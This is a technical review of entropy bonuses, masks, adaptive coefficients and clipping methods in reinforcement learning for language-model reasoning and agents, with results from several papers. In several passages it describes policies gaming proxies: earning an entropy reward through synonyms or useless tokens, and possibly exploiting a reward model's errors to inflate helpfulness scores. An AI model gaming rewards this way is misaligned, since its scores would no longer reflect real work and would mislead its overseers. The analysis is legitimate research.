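Shen's results are more favourable. In two training set-ups with six tests each, the model with the bonus scored higher on eight of the 12, lower on three and the same on one. It also needed less computing time to reach the best score of the model without a bonus: 49 GPU-hours instead of 57 in one set-up, and 215 instead of 237 in the other. These are modest gains from single comparisons, but they suggest that a small bonus can speed up learning even in a language model.

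In the same experiments, with β fixed at 0.002, entropy was steady at first but fluctuated wildly after about 175 steps, and the test score stopped improving at around the same time. Without a bonus, entropy had largely run out by then, and the score levelled off too. Shen reports the best checkpoint of each run, and Jiang and colleagues chose the one with the highest accuracy during training, so their accuracies in the table don't indicate whether a model got worse later.

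Rising entropy does not always end in gibberish. In another of Shen's runs, with a fixed coefficient and a bonus restricted to the more likely tokens, entropy surged partway through training. The answers became longer and repeated the same patterns of reasoning, but test scores stayed close to those of a run whose entropy remained under control, so the scores alone would not have revealed the change.

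The claim that no fixed coefficient is stable is therefore too strong, but the useful range can be narrow. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, β = 0.001 had almost no effect on entropy, while β = 0.005 destroyed the model. The range also depends on the dataset, as Mistral found, and on answer length.

The right coefficient may also change during a single run. How strongly the reward lowers entropy depends on how many groups contain both correct and wrong answers, and that number changes as the model improves. A coefficient that balances the reward early on can become too strong once the model solves most of its training questions. This would fit the late fluctuations in Shen's run, although no experiment there tested it.

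## Repairs that change what is paid for

Researchers have tried three broad approaches to stop entropy from collapsing when a plain entropy bonus fails on a language model: rewarding entropy only among likely tokens, adjusting the bonus's coefficient during training, and replacing the bonus with a different policy update. Most of these are also proxies for exploration, so a policy may be able to satisfy them without exploring.

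### Paying only for likely tokens

Jiang and colleagues designed SIREN after watching a plain bonus ruin their model. It works as follows:

1. At each position in an answer, find the nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Rescale those probabilities to add up to 1 and compute their entropy.
2. Within each answer, keep only the positions where this entropy is highest.
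3. Average the entropy over the kept positions in the batch. Call the result H̄.
4. Subtract β(H̄ − H₀)² from the objective, where H₀ is the value of H̄ at the start of training.

This penalty has the same gradient as an entropy bonus with coefficient 2β(H₀ − H̄). With the paper's β = 0.005, the coefficient is 0.005 when entropy is half a nat below its starting value and 0.001 when it is a tenth of a nat below. When entropy is above its starting value, the coefficient is negative, so the penalty pushes entropy back down.

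TRE, short for trust region entropy, also pays only for likely tokens. Huang and colleagues tested two versions. TRE-P uses a nucleus with p = 0.99, while TRE-K always uses the two most likely tokens. Both rescale the probabilities, compute the entropy and multiply it by

ln(vocabulary size) / ln(number of tokens in the set)

With two tokens in the nucleus and a vocabulary of 150,000, the multiplier is about 17, so an even choice between the two tokens gets the same bonus as an even choice over the whole vocabulary would get from a plain entropy bonus. If the nucleus contains only one token, TRE-P gives no bonus at that position.

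Shen takes a milder approach in AEnt, where the entropy bonus leaves out a fixed percentage of tokens, starting with the least likely. The main experiments used 33 and 25 per cent. If this is a percentage of the vocabulary, as the definition suggests, leaving out 33 per cent keeps about 100,000 of 150,000 tokens and lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. This would help explain why entropy still surged in the earlier run that combined this restricted bonus with a fixed coefficient.

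### What the masks leave open

With a nucleus mask, the entropy bonus no longer directly rewards useless tokens, but it still rewards synonyms. If "so", "thus" and "hence" fit a sentence equally well, choosing evenly among them yields 1.10 nats of entropy, although the argument stays the same. Concentrating the bonus on the most uncertain positions doesn't necessarily prevent this. The words that SIREN selected most often in a sample of mathematics answers included "Given", "To" and "Consider", which can introduce either a different approach to a problem or the same approach in different words. Shen suggests grouping similar actions before computing entropy, which would reduce the reward for synonyms, but leaves this to future work.

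Useless tokens can also get back into the nucleus, because the algorithm recalculates it from the current policy. Suppose one token has a probability of 97 per cent, another has 2.5 per cent, and the remaining 0.5 per cent is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. With p = 0.99, only the first two tokens are in the nucleus. A bonus on their entropy lowers the first token's score and raises the second's by the same amount, leaving the other scores unchanged. Once the two are equally likely, the softmax gives the other tokens 1.6 per cent in total. The original pair now has less than 99 per cent, so the nucleus expands to include some of the others, and the bonus then rewards spreading probability over them too.

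This calculation leaves out the task reward and the weights that tokens share in a real network, but it shows why a mask may need a second safeguard. When Jiang and colleagues removed the target from SIREN but kept both masks, average accuracy on single answers fell from 46.1 to 30.6 per cent, even though they had cut β to 0.0001.

TRE-K avoids this problem because its set always has two tokens. However, it rewards the policy for giving probability to the second token even where only one makes sense, such as the last digit of a sum. On the Countdown arithmetic task, the average probability of the most likely token rose to about 0.99 without a bonus. With TRE-K, it dropped to about 0.67 partway through training. With TRE-P, it recovered from an early fluctuation and settled at about 0.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that TRE-K disrupts the policy where the right distribution is sharp. Even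 so, TRE-K finished with 66.3 per cent accuracy on the smaller of their two models, compared with 63.2 per cent for the plain bonus.

They also tried a bonus that rewards only lowering the probability of the most likely token, regardless of which other tokens gain it. Training with this bonus scored 60.8 per cent on the same task, below the 64.1 per cent without a bonus.

### Steering the coefficient

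Adjusting the coefficient addresses a different weakness of the plain bonus, which is that a value that works early in training can be wrong later. The idea resembles the automatic tuning in soft actor-critic. Shen sets a lower and an upper limit for entropy and updates β after each training step:

- If entropy is below the lower limit, increase β by η × the shortfall.
- If entropy is above the upper limit, decrease β by η × the excess.
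- If entropy is between the limits, leave β alone.

In one set-up, the entropy limits were 0.15 and 0.24 nats, the step size η was 0.002, and the bonus coefficient β started at 0.002. If entropy stayed at 0.10 nats, β would rise by 0.0001 per step and reach its maximum of 0.009 after 70 steps. β could never fall below 0.0006, so the algorithm rewarded entropy even when it was above the upper limit.

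The training algorithm for Skywork-OR1 (2025), a family of open reasoning models, applies the entropy bonus only while entropy is at or below a target. It raises the bonus coefficient by a fixed amount when entropy is below the target and lowers it by the same amount when entropy is above the target.

Meeting a target for average entropy doesn't determine where the entropy is. An answer of 1,000 tokens with an average of 0.3 nats could have 0.3 nats at every position. It could also have about 430 50/50 choices between two synonyms and no uncertainty anywhere else. The average would be the same if 25 tokens were chosen at random from the whole vocabulary and the model were certain about the rest, but those 25 would probably ruin the answer. The task reward discourages this last case, but the controller responds to all three in the same way.

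In Shen's direct comparison, the adaptive coefficient prevented the entropy surge mentioned above but gave about the same test scores as a constant coefficient.

### Changing the update instead

PPO and GRPO limit how far several updates on the same batch can move the policy. If a token belongs to a better-than-average answer, the algorithm stops reinforcing it once its probability has risen by a set proportion, usually 20 per cent. This upper limit mainly holds back unlikely tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 would need a probability above 1 to reach it.

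*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system built on GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28 per cent and leaves the lower limit at 20. The unlikely token can now reach a probability of 0.0128 before its reinforcement stops. Mistral also used a higher upper limit for its reasoning model after the entropy bonus had failed. This change doesn't reward randomness, so a policy gains nothing by choosing tokens at random. But it sets no target for entropy, and entropy can keep rising.

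Petrenko and colleagues therefore made the limit adjustable in ADAPO. It starts at 28 per cent, and after each round the algorithm compares entropy with its initial value. If entropy is lower, the algorithm multiplies the limit by 1.05, up to 32 per cent, and if entropy is higher, by 0.95, down to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent the method is the same as ordinary clipping, which has no term that pushes entropy down. In their tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, entropy at ADAPO's best checkpoints was about two to three times its initial value, depending on the task, so the controller did not keep entropy close to that value.

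Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act on the tokens that reduce entropy most. These are usually tokens that are already likely and also have a high advantage. The algorithm finds them in two steps:

1. For each token, subtract the average advantage from its advantage and the average log-probability from its log-probability.
2. Multiply the two results and select tokens with the highest products.

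Clip-Cov leaves selected tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them but adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. Neither rewards adding randomness. The easiest way to minimize KL-Cov's penalty is to leave the policy unchanged, which preserves entropy but also prevents learning.

### Two versions of REPO

Petrenko and colleagues also propose REPO, which changes each token's advantage from A to

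A − β [ln π(a) − average ln π]

REPO raises the advantage of tokens that are less likely than average and lowers the advantage of more likely ones. One version, REPO-D, is provably equivalent to adding an entropy bonus. It saves memory because it needs only the probability of the sampled token, whereas the usual calculation needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. But REPO-D still rewards useless tokens, just as the plain bonus does.

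REPO-R, the version tested, scales the change by the size of the advantage. It multiplies a positive advantage by 1 − ζ ln π(a) and a negative one by 1 + ζ ln π(a), without letting either advantage change sign. With ζ = 0.05, a token with a probability of 1 per cent gets 23 per cent more credit in a correct answer and 23 per cent less blame in a wrong one.

If every answer to a question is wrong, every advantage is zero and REPO-R has no effect, unlike a plain entropy bonus. However, REPO-R gives extra credit to a rare synonym in a correct answer, whether or not the reasoning is new, and it penalizes rare mistakes less.

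A controller doubles ζ when entropy is below its initial value and halves ζ when entropy is above it. Starting from 0.001, ζ can reach its maximum of 0.05 in six rounds. If ζ becomes very small while entropy is still too high, the controller makes ζ negative, so the method favours likely tokens.

### SIREN's results

Jiang and colleagues themselves trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SIREN and with several alternatives. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over five sets of mathematics problems. A majority vote takes the most common answer among several samples.

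| Method | Majority vote | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy control | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Plain bonus, β = 0.001 | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2 | 43.0 |
| KL-Cov | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| SIREN's target without its masks | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |

SIREN beats the plain bonus by 5.4 points on majority votes but by only 1.6 on single answers. The test includes two AIME competitions of 30 questions each, and SIREN's majority votes got five more of those 60 questions right. Because the average gives each set of problems equal weight, these five questions account for 3.3 of the 5.4 points.

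The plain bonus was also a weak baseline, since it hardly affected entropy at this β. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the test problems, which tends to inflate scores and can favour a run whose scores fluctuate more.

The target alone produced more than half of the gain in majority-vote score over the plain bonus, but its single-answer accuracy was lower than with no entropy control. Adding just one of the two masks to the target reduced the majority-vote score to about 49. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the masks work best together, but they report no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a few points may be mostly noise.

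SIREN also had the highest averages on two other models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, its single-answer accuracy was 37.0 per cent, compared with 36.3 without entropy control and 35.2 with the plain bonus.

### Results for AEnt and TRE

Shen compared AEnt with a fixed plain bonus in two training set-ups. Averaged over six sets of problems, AEnt scored 46.8 per cent in the first set-up and 64.4 in the second, compared with 45.2 and 62.5 for the plain bonus. About half of the gain in each set-up came from AIME, where AEnt got six more of 120 attempts right (four attempts at each of 30 questions). In the first set-up, AEnt took 35 GPU-hours to match the best score reached without a bonus, while the plain bonus took 49. Since AEnt changes both which tokens count towards the bonus and the coefficient, these scores don't show which change helped.

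Huang and colleagues used larger test sets of 5,000 questions, with eight answers to each. Their results for TRE-P and the alternatives, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | No bonus | Plain bonus | KL-Cov | TRE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
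| 7 billion parameters, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 75.3 |

TRE-P came first in every row, but its lead over KL-Cov on MATH with the smaller model was only 0.05 points before rounding. The gains on Countdown are more convincing, especially for the larger model. The researchers compared nucleus sizes using the same test scores, so the winning setting may look a little better than it would on new questions.

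TRE-P's largest reported advantage was on writing helpful replies, where, with the smaller model, it scored 3.88 and the plain bonus scored 3.19. The same reward model supplied the training reward and scored the final replies, on a range from about −3.5 to 4.0. A score so close to the maximum could mean that the replies were better or that they exploited the reward model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues say they did not examine whether such exploitation occurred.

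### A fairer test of the plain bonus

Petrenko and colleagues gave the plain bonus an adaptive coefficient, adjusted by the same kind of controller that REPO uses. They tested it on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate, in per cent, on the normal test set over three training runs.

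| Method | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46 ± 1 | 67 ± 3 |
| GRPO with an adaptive plain bonus | 48 ± 3 | 71 ± 2 |
| REPO-R | 49 ± 1 | 73 ± 4 |
| DAPO | 51 ± 3 | 73 ± 4 |
| ADAPO | 53 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 |
| RLOO | 53 ± 5 | 77 ± 2 |

The plain entropy bonus with an adaptive coefficient scored within one or two points of REPO-R, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. On this task, adjusting the coefficient may therefore matter more than how the method distributes the bonus. ADAPO did better than both without rewarding entropy.

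Without any entropy control, RLOO, a method related to GRPO, did about as well as ADAPO. RLOO makes one update from each batch and then collects new answers, so it avoids the repeated updates that speed up entropy collapse, though its entropy still fell by 36 per cent on the 32-billion-parameter model. Some of ADAPO's benefit may therefore come from repairing damage that GRPO does by reusing data. Designers may still prefer to reuse data and add a repair, because reuse makes training easier to spread over many machines.

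The repairs made little difference on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME questions, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 51 per cent with GRPO, 49 with REPO-R and 46 with ADAPO. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the models had already trained heavily on this kind of problem and had little left to discover.

The benefit was clearer when the 8-billion-parameter model trained on one task and then the other. A model trained with GRPO lost most of its entropy on the first task and then learned the second poorly. Models trained with DAPO or REPO-R kept more entropy and learned the second task better, whichever task came first, in results averaged over three runs.

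## More uncertain words, fewer different answers

Most of the repairs in the last section measure entropy one token at a time. This is easy to compute, but the designer wants the model to try different solutions to a question. A model can become less certain about each word while more of its attempts reach the same answer.

### Two measures from the same 32 attempts

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared language models before and after RLVR on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model attempted every question 32 times, and the researchers calculated two entropies from the attempts. Token-level entropy is policy entropy averaged over the positions in an attempt and then over the attempts:

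token-level entropy = average over attempts of (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

Here H₁ is the entropy of the distribution from which the model picks the first token, and T is the number of tokens in the attempt. Answer-level entropy depends only on the final answers:

answer-level entropy = −Σ p(j) ln p(j)

where p(j) is the share of the 32 attempts that end in answer j. Attempts that never reach an answer count together as one more answer. The result is zero if all 32 attempts agree and ln 32, about 3.47, if they all differ.

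The table shows averages over the five problem sets, before and after training.

| Trained model | Accuracy (%) | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
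| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Token entropy rose in two of the five trained models and fell in the other three, while answer entropy fell in all five. Each measure moved in the same direction for a given model on all five problem sets. Of the two 7-billion-parameter models, which started from the same base model, Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy but slightly higher answer entropy, again on every set.

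ProRL's result is harder to interpret because its attempts got shorter. The entropy of a whole text is the expected sum of its token entropies, so multiplying the average token entropy by the length gives a rough total. ProRL's attempts shrank from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500, which lowers the total from roughly 4,600 nats to 3,400. Its texts probably became less varied overall, even though the average token became more uncertain. DAPO-32B is a clearer case because its texts became far more varied while its answers became less varied. Its attempts grew from about 1,400 tokens to 5,000, and its total entropy rose more than fivefold.

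### Is the loss of different answers a loss?

Some fall in answer entropy is expected when training succeeds. Suppose 16 of 32 attempts give the right answer and the other 16 give 16 different wrong ones. The answer entropy is 2.08 nats. If training raises the number of right answers to 24 and the other eight are still all different, the entropy falls to 1.08 nats without any loss of useful variety.

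Rising accuracy does not fully explain the fall in answer entropy. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured answer entropy over 256 attempts per question for two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Answer entropy fell after RLVR at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original models had never or almost never solved. Accuracy on those questions hardly improved, so the models must have been settling on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did not measure token entropy, so their result supports only the claim that answer entropy falls.

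A more direct test is whether the trained model, given enough attempts, can still solve the problems the original could. Wu and colleagues gave ProRL and its base model 8,192 attempts at each of 1,547 mathematics questions. Both models solved 1,355 of them, ProRL alone solved five, and the base model alone solved 56. On AIME 2024, ProRL was correct on 46 per cent of single attempts, compared with 31 per cent for the base model, but over all attempts ProRL solved 25 of the 30 questions and the base model solved 28.

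With so many attempts, some of the base model's successes may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would almost certainly find the right one within 8,192 tries. A model with more scattered answers gets more of them right by luck. The two AIME sets account for only seven of the 56 losses, but guesses can succeed on the other sets too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances matter at this scale.

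Sampling noise is a problem when each question gets fewer attempts. Kim and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 18 test questions between one and four times in 256 attempts, and that after RLVR it failed to solve three of them at all. They take this as a sign that training trades success on hard questions for success on easy ones. But a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 new attempts. If the 18 questions were spread evenly over one to four successes, chance alone would leave two or three of them unsolved.

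### The same measures with an entropy bonus

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, applied both measures to models that they had trained with an entropy bonus, at β = 0.0001. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in four ways and a small Llama model in two, and tested each on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, with 256 attempts per question. That gives 12 comparisons with the original models:

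| Token entropy | Answer entropy | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Fell | 1 |
| Unchanged | Fell | 1 |
| Fell | Fell | 7 |
| Fell | Rose | 3 |

Token entropy rose while answer entropy fell in only one comparison, on AMC 2023 with the Qwen model trained with GRPO-N, a variant of GRPO that learns only from attempts that score below their group's average. Token entropy rose only slightly, from 0.118 to 0.124, while answer entropy fell from 2.563 to 1.741. (These figures are probably in bits, since one value for the Llama model is higher than the maximum possible in nats with 256 attempts.) The three comparisons in the opposite direction all come from the Qwen model on AIME 2025, where token entropy fell by 31 to 60 per cent and answer entropy rose by about 1 per cent or less.

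On AMC 2023, the model trained with GRPO-N had almost twice the token entropy of the one trained with ordinary GRPO (0.124 against 0.063), but only 4 per cent more answer entropy. A designer looking only at token entropy would expect a much larger difference in how varied the answers were.

The extra token entropy may have been of some use. With 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 question, the GRPO-N model solved 20 of the 30 and the GRPO model solved 14, although their answer entropies were again almost the same. GRPO-N had no such advantage on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 72.2 per cent, GRPO solved 72.6 per cent and the original model solved 88.0 per cent. Answer entropy is therefore also an imperfect measure of coverage, because it reflects how evenly attempts spread over answers, and one rare correct answer among 256 barely changes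 it.

### Varying the wording or varying the method

Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One policy always pairs the ends (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on), then chooses evenly between "so" and "thus" before stating the total. Another policy always writes "so", but chooses evenly at the start between pairing the ends and adding the numbers one at a time. Each policy makes one 50/50 choice, which has 0.69 nats of entropy. If their solutions are equally long, their token-level entropies are the same.

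The difference matters when the numbers are unevenly spaced, because pairing then gives the wrong total and only adding them one at a time works. The policy that varies its wording fails on every attempt, so GRPO learns nothing from the question. The policy that varies its method succeeds about half the time, so about 99 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers, which GRPO can learn from.

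Answer-level entropy distinguishes the two policies on the uneven sum, where it is zero for the first and about 0.69 nats for the second, but not on the original sum, because both methods give 5,050. In a real example from Yao and colleagues, models trained with GRPO and GRPO-N also took different routes to the same final answer, correctly answering 21 on one AMC question. The GRPO model first wrote code that failed twice with the same type of error. The GRPO-N model wrote code that ran but gave a misleading result, and then turned to algebra.

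The reward in RLVR depends only on the final answer, so a method that succeeds more often earns more reward on average, but choosing "so" over "thus" makes no difference. An entropy bonus pushes the policy towards an even split in both cases, and the reward offsets this only where the choice affects success. Under the exponential rule, if one method succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the best policy at β = 0.1 picks the better method 98 per cent of the time but still splits evenly between the synonyms. The bonus therefore preserves all of the variety in wording but very little of the variety in method.

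This is a reason to expect a bonus to make the two entropies diverge, but it does not explain why token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B. Those models came from complete training recipes with many components, and Wu and colleagues note that it would take matched experiments to identify the effect of each one.

### Where the entropy sits in a chain of reasoning

When a language model works through a maths problem, most of its uncertainty falls on a minority of tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the open model Qwen3-8B answer AIME questions and measured the entropy at more than a million token positions. At just over half of them, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, so one token had a probability above 99.8 per cent. Only a fifth had more than 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens.

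The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose", which connect steps or introduce assumptions. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often determine which way the reasoning goes next.

They tested this by changing the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered. They used one temperature at the forks, the positions with entropy above 0.672 nats, and another everywhere else. Raising the temperature at the forks gave much better scores than raising it elsewhere, which could even produce nonsense. Lowering it at the forks hurt performance more than lowering it elsewhere.

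This explains why an equal bonus at every token is poorly targeted. A 60/40 choice between two tokens can gain only 0.02 nats by becoming 50/50, while a position where one token is nearly certain can gain far more by shifting probability to useless tokens. Most of the possible increase in entropy is therefore at positions where there is no real choice to make.

Wang, Yu and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, and prefer DAPO's higher clipping limit because it mostly affects tokens that are already uncertain. But their own training runs had no entropy bonus, so they did not compare it with the higher limit. They did test which tokens matter most when training on the task reward. When they discarded the updates for the 80 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, average accuracy over six problem sets rose from 66.6 to 70.7 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. The gain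 was 3 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and half a point for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on only the low-entropy 80 per cent did much worse. The models trained on the remaining 20 per cent also wrote longer solutions, which may account for some of the gain.

At a high-entropy token, the model may only be choosing between synonyms rather than between methods. The temperature test measured scores, not the number of different methods, so its results don't show how often this happens.

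### High entropy as a marker of useful steps

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, make the best case for treating token entropy as a sign of exploration. They found that high entropy coincides with pivotal words that connect steps of an argument, with self-checking and correction, and with kinds of reasoning the original model rarely used. They improved pass@k by adding to each token's advantage a term that grows with the entropy at its position.

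Their method treats the entropy as a fixed number when computing the update, so the model gets extra credit for the tokens it chose at uncertain points but no direct reward for making those points more uncertain. The finding is about where useful steps occur, and it doesn't imply that adding entropy elsewhere would create more of them.

Better reasoning doesn't always come with more of these words, either. Kim and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively" in their two models' solutions. After RLVR, both models were more accurate and used these phrases substantially less often, while their solutions stayed about the same length.

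### Training a model to be more certain

Some researchers have reversed the sign of the bonus. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues trained models to lower their own entropy, without using correct answers or any other task reward. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this worked about as well as training with GRPO or RLOO on 60,000 questions with known answers.

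A model can gain this much because its most common answer is often better than a typical single attempt. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 60.6 per cent of single attempts, but its most common answer was right for 72.0 per cent of questions. Always giving that answer would raise its accuracy by more than 11 points without teaching it any new mathematics.

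Judging by the same figures, the gain would end once every attempt agreed with the majority, because training would have nothing left to sharpen. The model would then solve only 72.0 per cent of questions however many attempts it had, whereas the original solved 97.2 per cent with 256 attempts. If the majority answer is wrong, training makes the model more certain of it.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) later found limits to several rewards based on a model's own confidence, including one for low token entropy. These rewards improved base models early in training, sometimes as much as verifiable rewards did, but further training made the models worse than when they started. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

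Low entropy is therefore a gameable proxy too. It accompanies correct answers while the model's preferences are mostly right, but a model can always lower its entropy further by repeating itself. In the runs Wu and colleagues measured, accuracy rose both in the two models whose token entropy increased and in the three where it decreased, so the direction of the change is a poor indicator of whether training is working.

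### Which of these runs paid for entropy

Wu and colleagues do not report which of their five models trained with an entropy bonus. The two whose token entropy rose, ProRL and DAPO, probably did not. The methods the paper lists for ProRL, such as looser clipping and periodic resets of the reference model, do not include a bonus, and DAPO also relies on clipping. Skywork-OR1's training algorithm does add a bonus when entropy is low, and that model's token entropy fell by more than half.

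Kim and colleagues list no entropy coefficient among the settings for the 3-billion-parameter model they trained. Their smaller model was a public one that others had trained. Yao and colleagues used an entropy bonus in every run, so without a run at β = 0 for comparison, we can't tell what the bonus contributed.

The measurements therefore show that the proxy and the target can diverge, but not that a bonus caused the divergence. Showing that would require training the same model on the same questions with and without a bonus, then measuring both entropies and the number of different methods, which neither entropy captures.

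## Entropy that rises when nothing pays for it

A language model's entropy can rise sharply in training even when the objective contains no entropy bonus. For example, DAPO-32B's token entropy rose although its training recipe probably didn't reward it. High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a model has gamed a bonus.

Some of these rises are harmless, such as the temporary rise while training moves probability away from a wrong answer the model favoured. In the experiments below, entropy rose further while progress stalled or output got worse.

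### Was the coefficient really zero?

In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied DAPO on mathematics problems. They state that they left entropy out of the loss, so β was zero. They also left out the common penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language models to act over several turns. They don't state an entropy coefficient, but it was very likely zero. Their objective has no entropy term, and their settings list only a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They used the open-source training framework verl, whose *Config Explanation* gives the default entropy coefficient as 0.0 since version 0.3. An older version or a changed setting could still have added a bonus.

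The penalty in these agent runs could raise entropy too. If the policy has become less random than the starting model, the penalty pulls it back towards the starting model's probabilities. It doesn't push the policy to become more random than the starting model.

### Agents that become erratic and recover

Li and colleagues used three tasks. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in a text-based world, with up to 25 steps per attempt. In WebShop, it has ten steps to find and buy a product that fits an instruction, in a simulated shop with over 1.1 million products. In the third task, it answers questions using a search engine.

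They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and GiGPO, a variant that also compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. Entropy went through a repeating cycle:

1. Entropy falls as the model learns the required format for its actions. The share of valid actions climbs quickly and levels off. This phase was short or missing in the Llama models, which had practised on examples of agent behaviour beforehand.
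2. Entropy rises sharply, while the reward stalls or falls.
3. Entropy subsides and correct attempts become more likely again, until the next rise.

Li and colleagues plot these swings but don't give their size in nats, so the swings are hard to compare with the rise to 11.9 nats that Hu and colleagues saw with an entropy bonus.

The researchers collected 1,024 attempts at each of several checkpoints to see what the agents were writing. They counted how often agents repeated a sentence within a response and how often, in WebShop, they chose product attributes that weren't on the page. Both became more common when entropy rose.

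Some of the damage lasted after entropy had fallen. An agent that repeats itself but still buys the right product earns the full reward, so training reinforces the repetition along with the successful choices. In one run, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model never recovered, and its success rate on WebShop ended at zero.

### How penalising a failure can hurt a success

Li and colleagues trace the rise to interference between similar attempts. In a neural network, all attempts share the same weights, so an update that makes one attempt less likely can do the same to others that resemble it. For a group of attempts at one task, the change in the log-probability of attempt i is proportional to

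Σ A(j) · ⟨g(i), g(j)⟩

where the sum runs over every attempt j in the group. A(j) is that attempt's advantage, and g(j) is the gradient that would make it more likely. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way.

Suppose a group contains one successful attempt with an advantage of +1 and one failure with an advantage of −1. The table shows how their log-probabilities change, up to a common step size. The success's gradient has length 1 throughout, and a similarity of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction.

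| Length of the failure's gradient | Similarity | Change for the success | Change for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −3.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The success becomes less likely only in the last row, where the two gradients are similar and the failure's gradient is longer. Similar gradients alone don't make the success less likely, because the advantages add up to zero and equal overlaps cancel out. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Failures may have longer gradients because they contain more unlikely tokens, which produce larger gradients than likely ones.

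If both attempts become less likely, other attempts must become more likely. Suppose two similar attempts each have a probability of 45 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent is spread evenly over 1,000 others. The entropy is 1.64 nats. If interference lowers both to 40 per cent and the others share the difference equally, the entropy rises to 2.44 nats, even though the objective doesn't reward entropy.

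This effect is missing from the rule that entropy falls when advantages and log-probabilities correlate positively, because that rule assumes the gradients of different actions don't overlap. Petrenko and colleagues derive the effect from a fuller formula, which adds a term for every pair of different actions, weighted by how much their gradients overlap.

The explanation also accounts for the recovery. As the policy becomes more random, its attempts differ more and interfere less, so the reward can again make the successful ones more likely. The policy then concentrates on a few similar attempts, and interference returns.

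Li and colleagues measured the overlaps around one eruption, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop. Just before the eruption, failures overlapped more with the rest of their group than successes did. Afterwards, this difference mostly disappeared and partly reversed. The timing fits the explanation, but with only one event, something else could have caused both changes.

They also found that attempts at the three agent tasks had more similar internal representations than replies to general chat prompts did. They argue that this kind of cycle doesn't occur when a model answers a mathematics problem in one go, but chat replies are not the right comparison for that claim.

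### Separating right from wrong attempts

If similarity causes the rise, making the attempts less similar should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this with SEAL, which adds a small classifier during training. The classifier takes the model's internal representation of each token and predicts whether the token comes from a successful attempt. Training the model to make this prediction easier pushes the representations of successes and failures apart.

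With SEAL, entropy rose less sharply and the agents repeated themselves less. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the success rate, in per cent, over three GRPO training runs.

| Model and task | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 91.3 ± 2.4 | 94.2 ± 2.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, WebShop | 67.1 ± 4.1 | 77.0 ± 3.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 82.2 ± 2.6 | 83.4 ± 2.8 |
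| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 77.0 ± 1.8 | 77.7 ± 1.2 |

Only the Llama result on WebShop is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The 1-billion-parameter model reached 79.7 per cent instead of zero, but that compares single runs.

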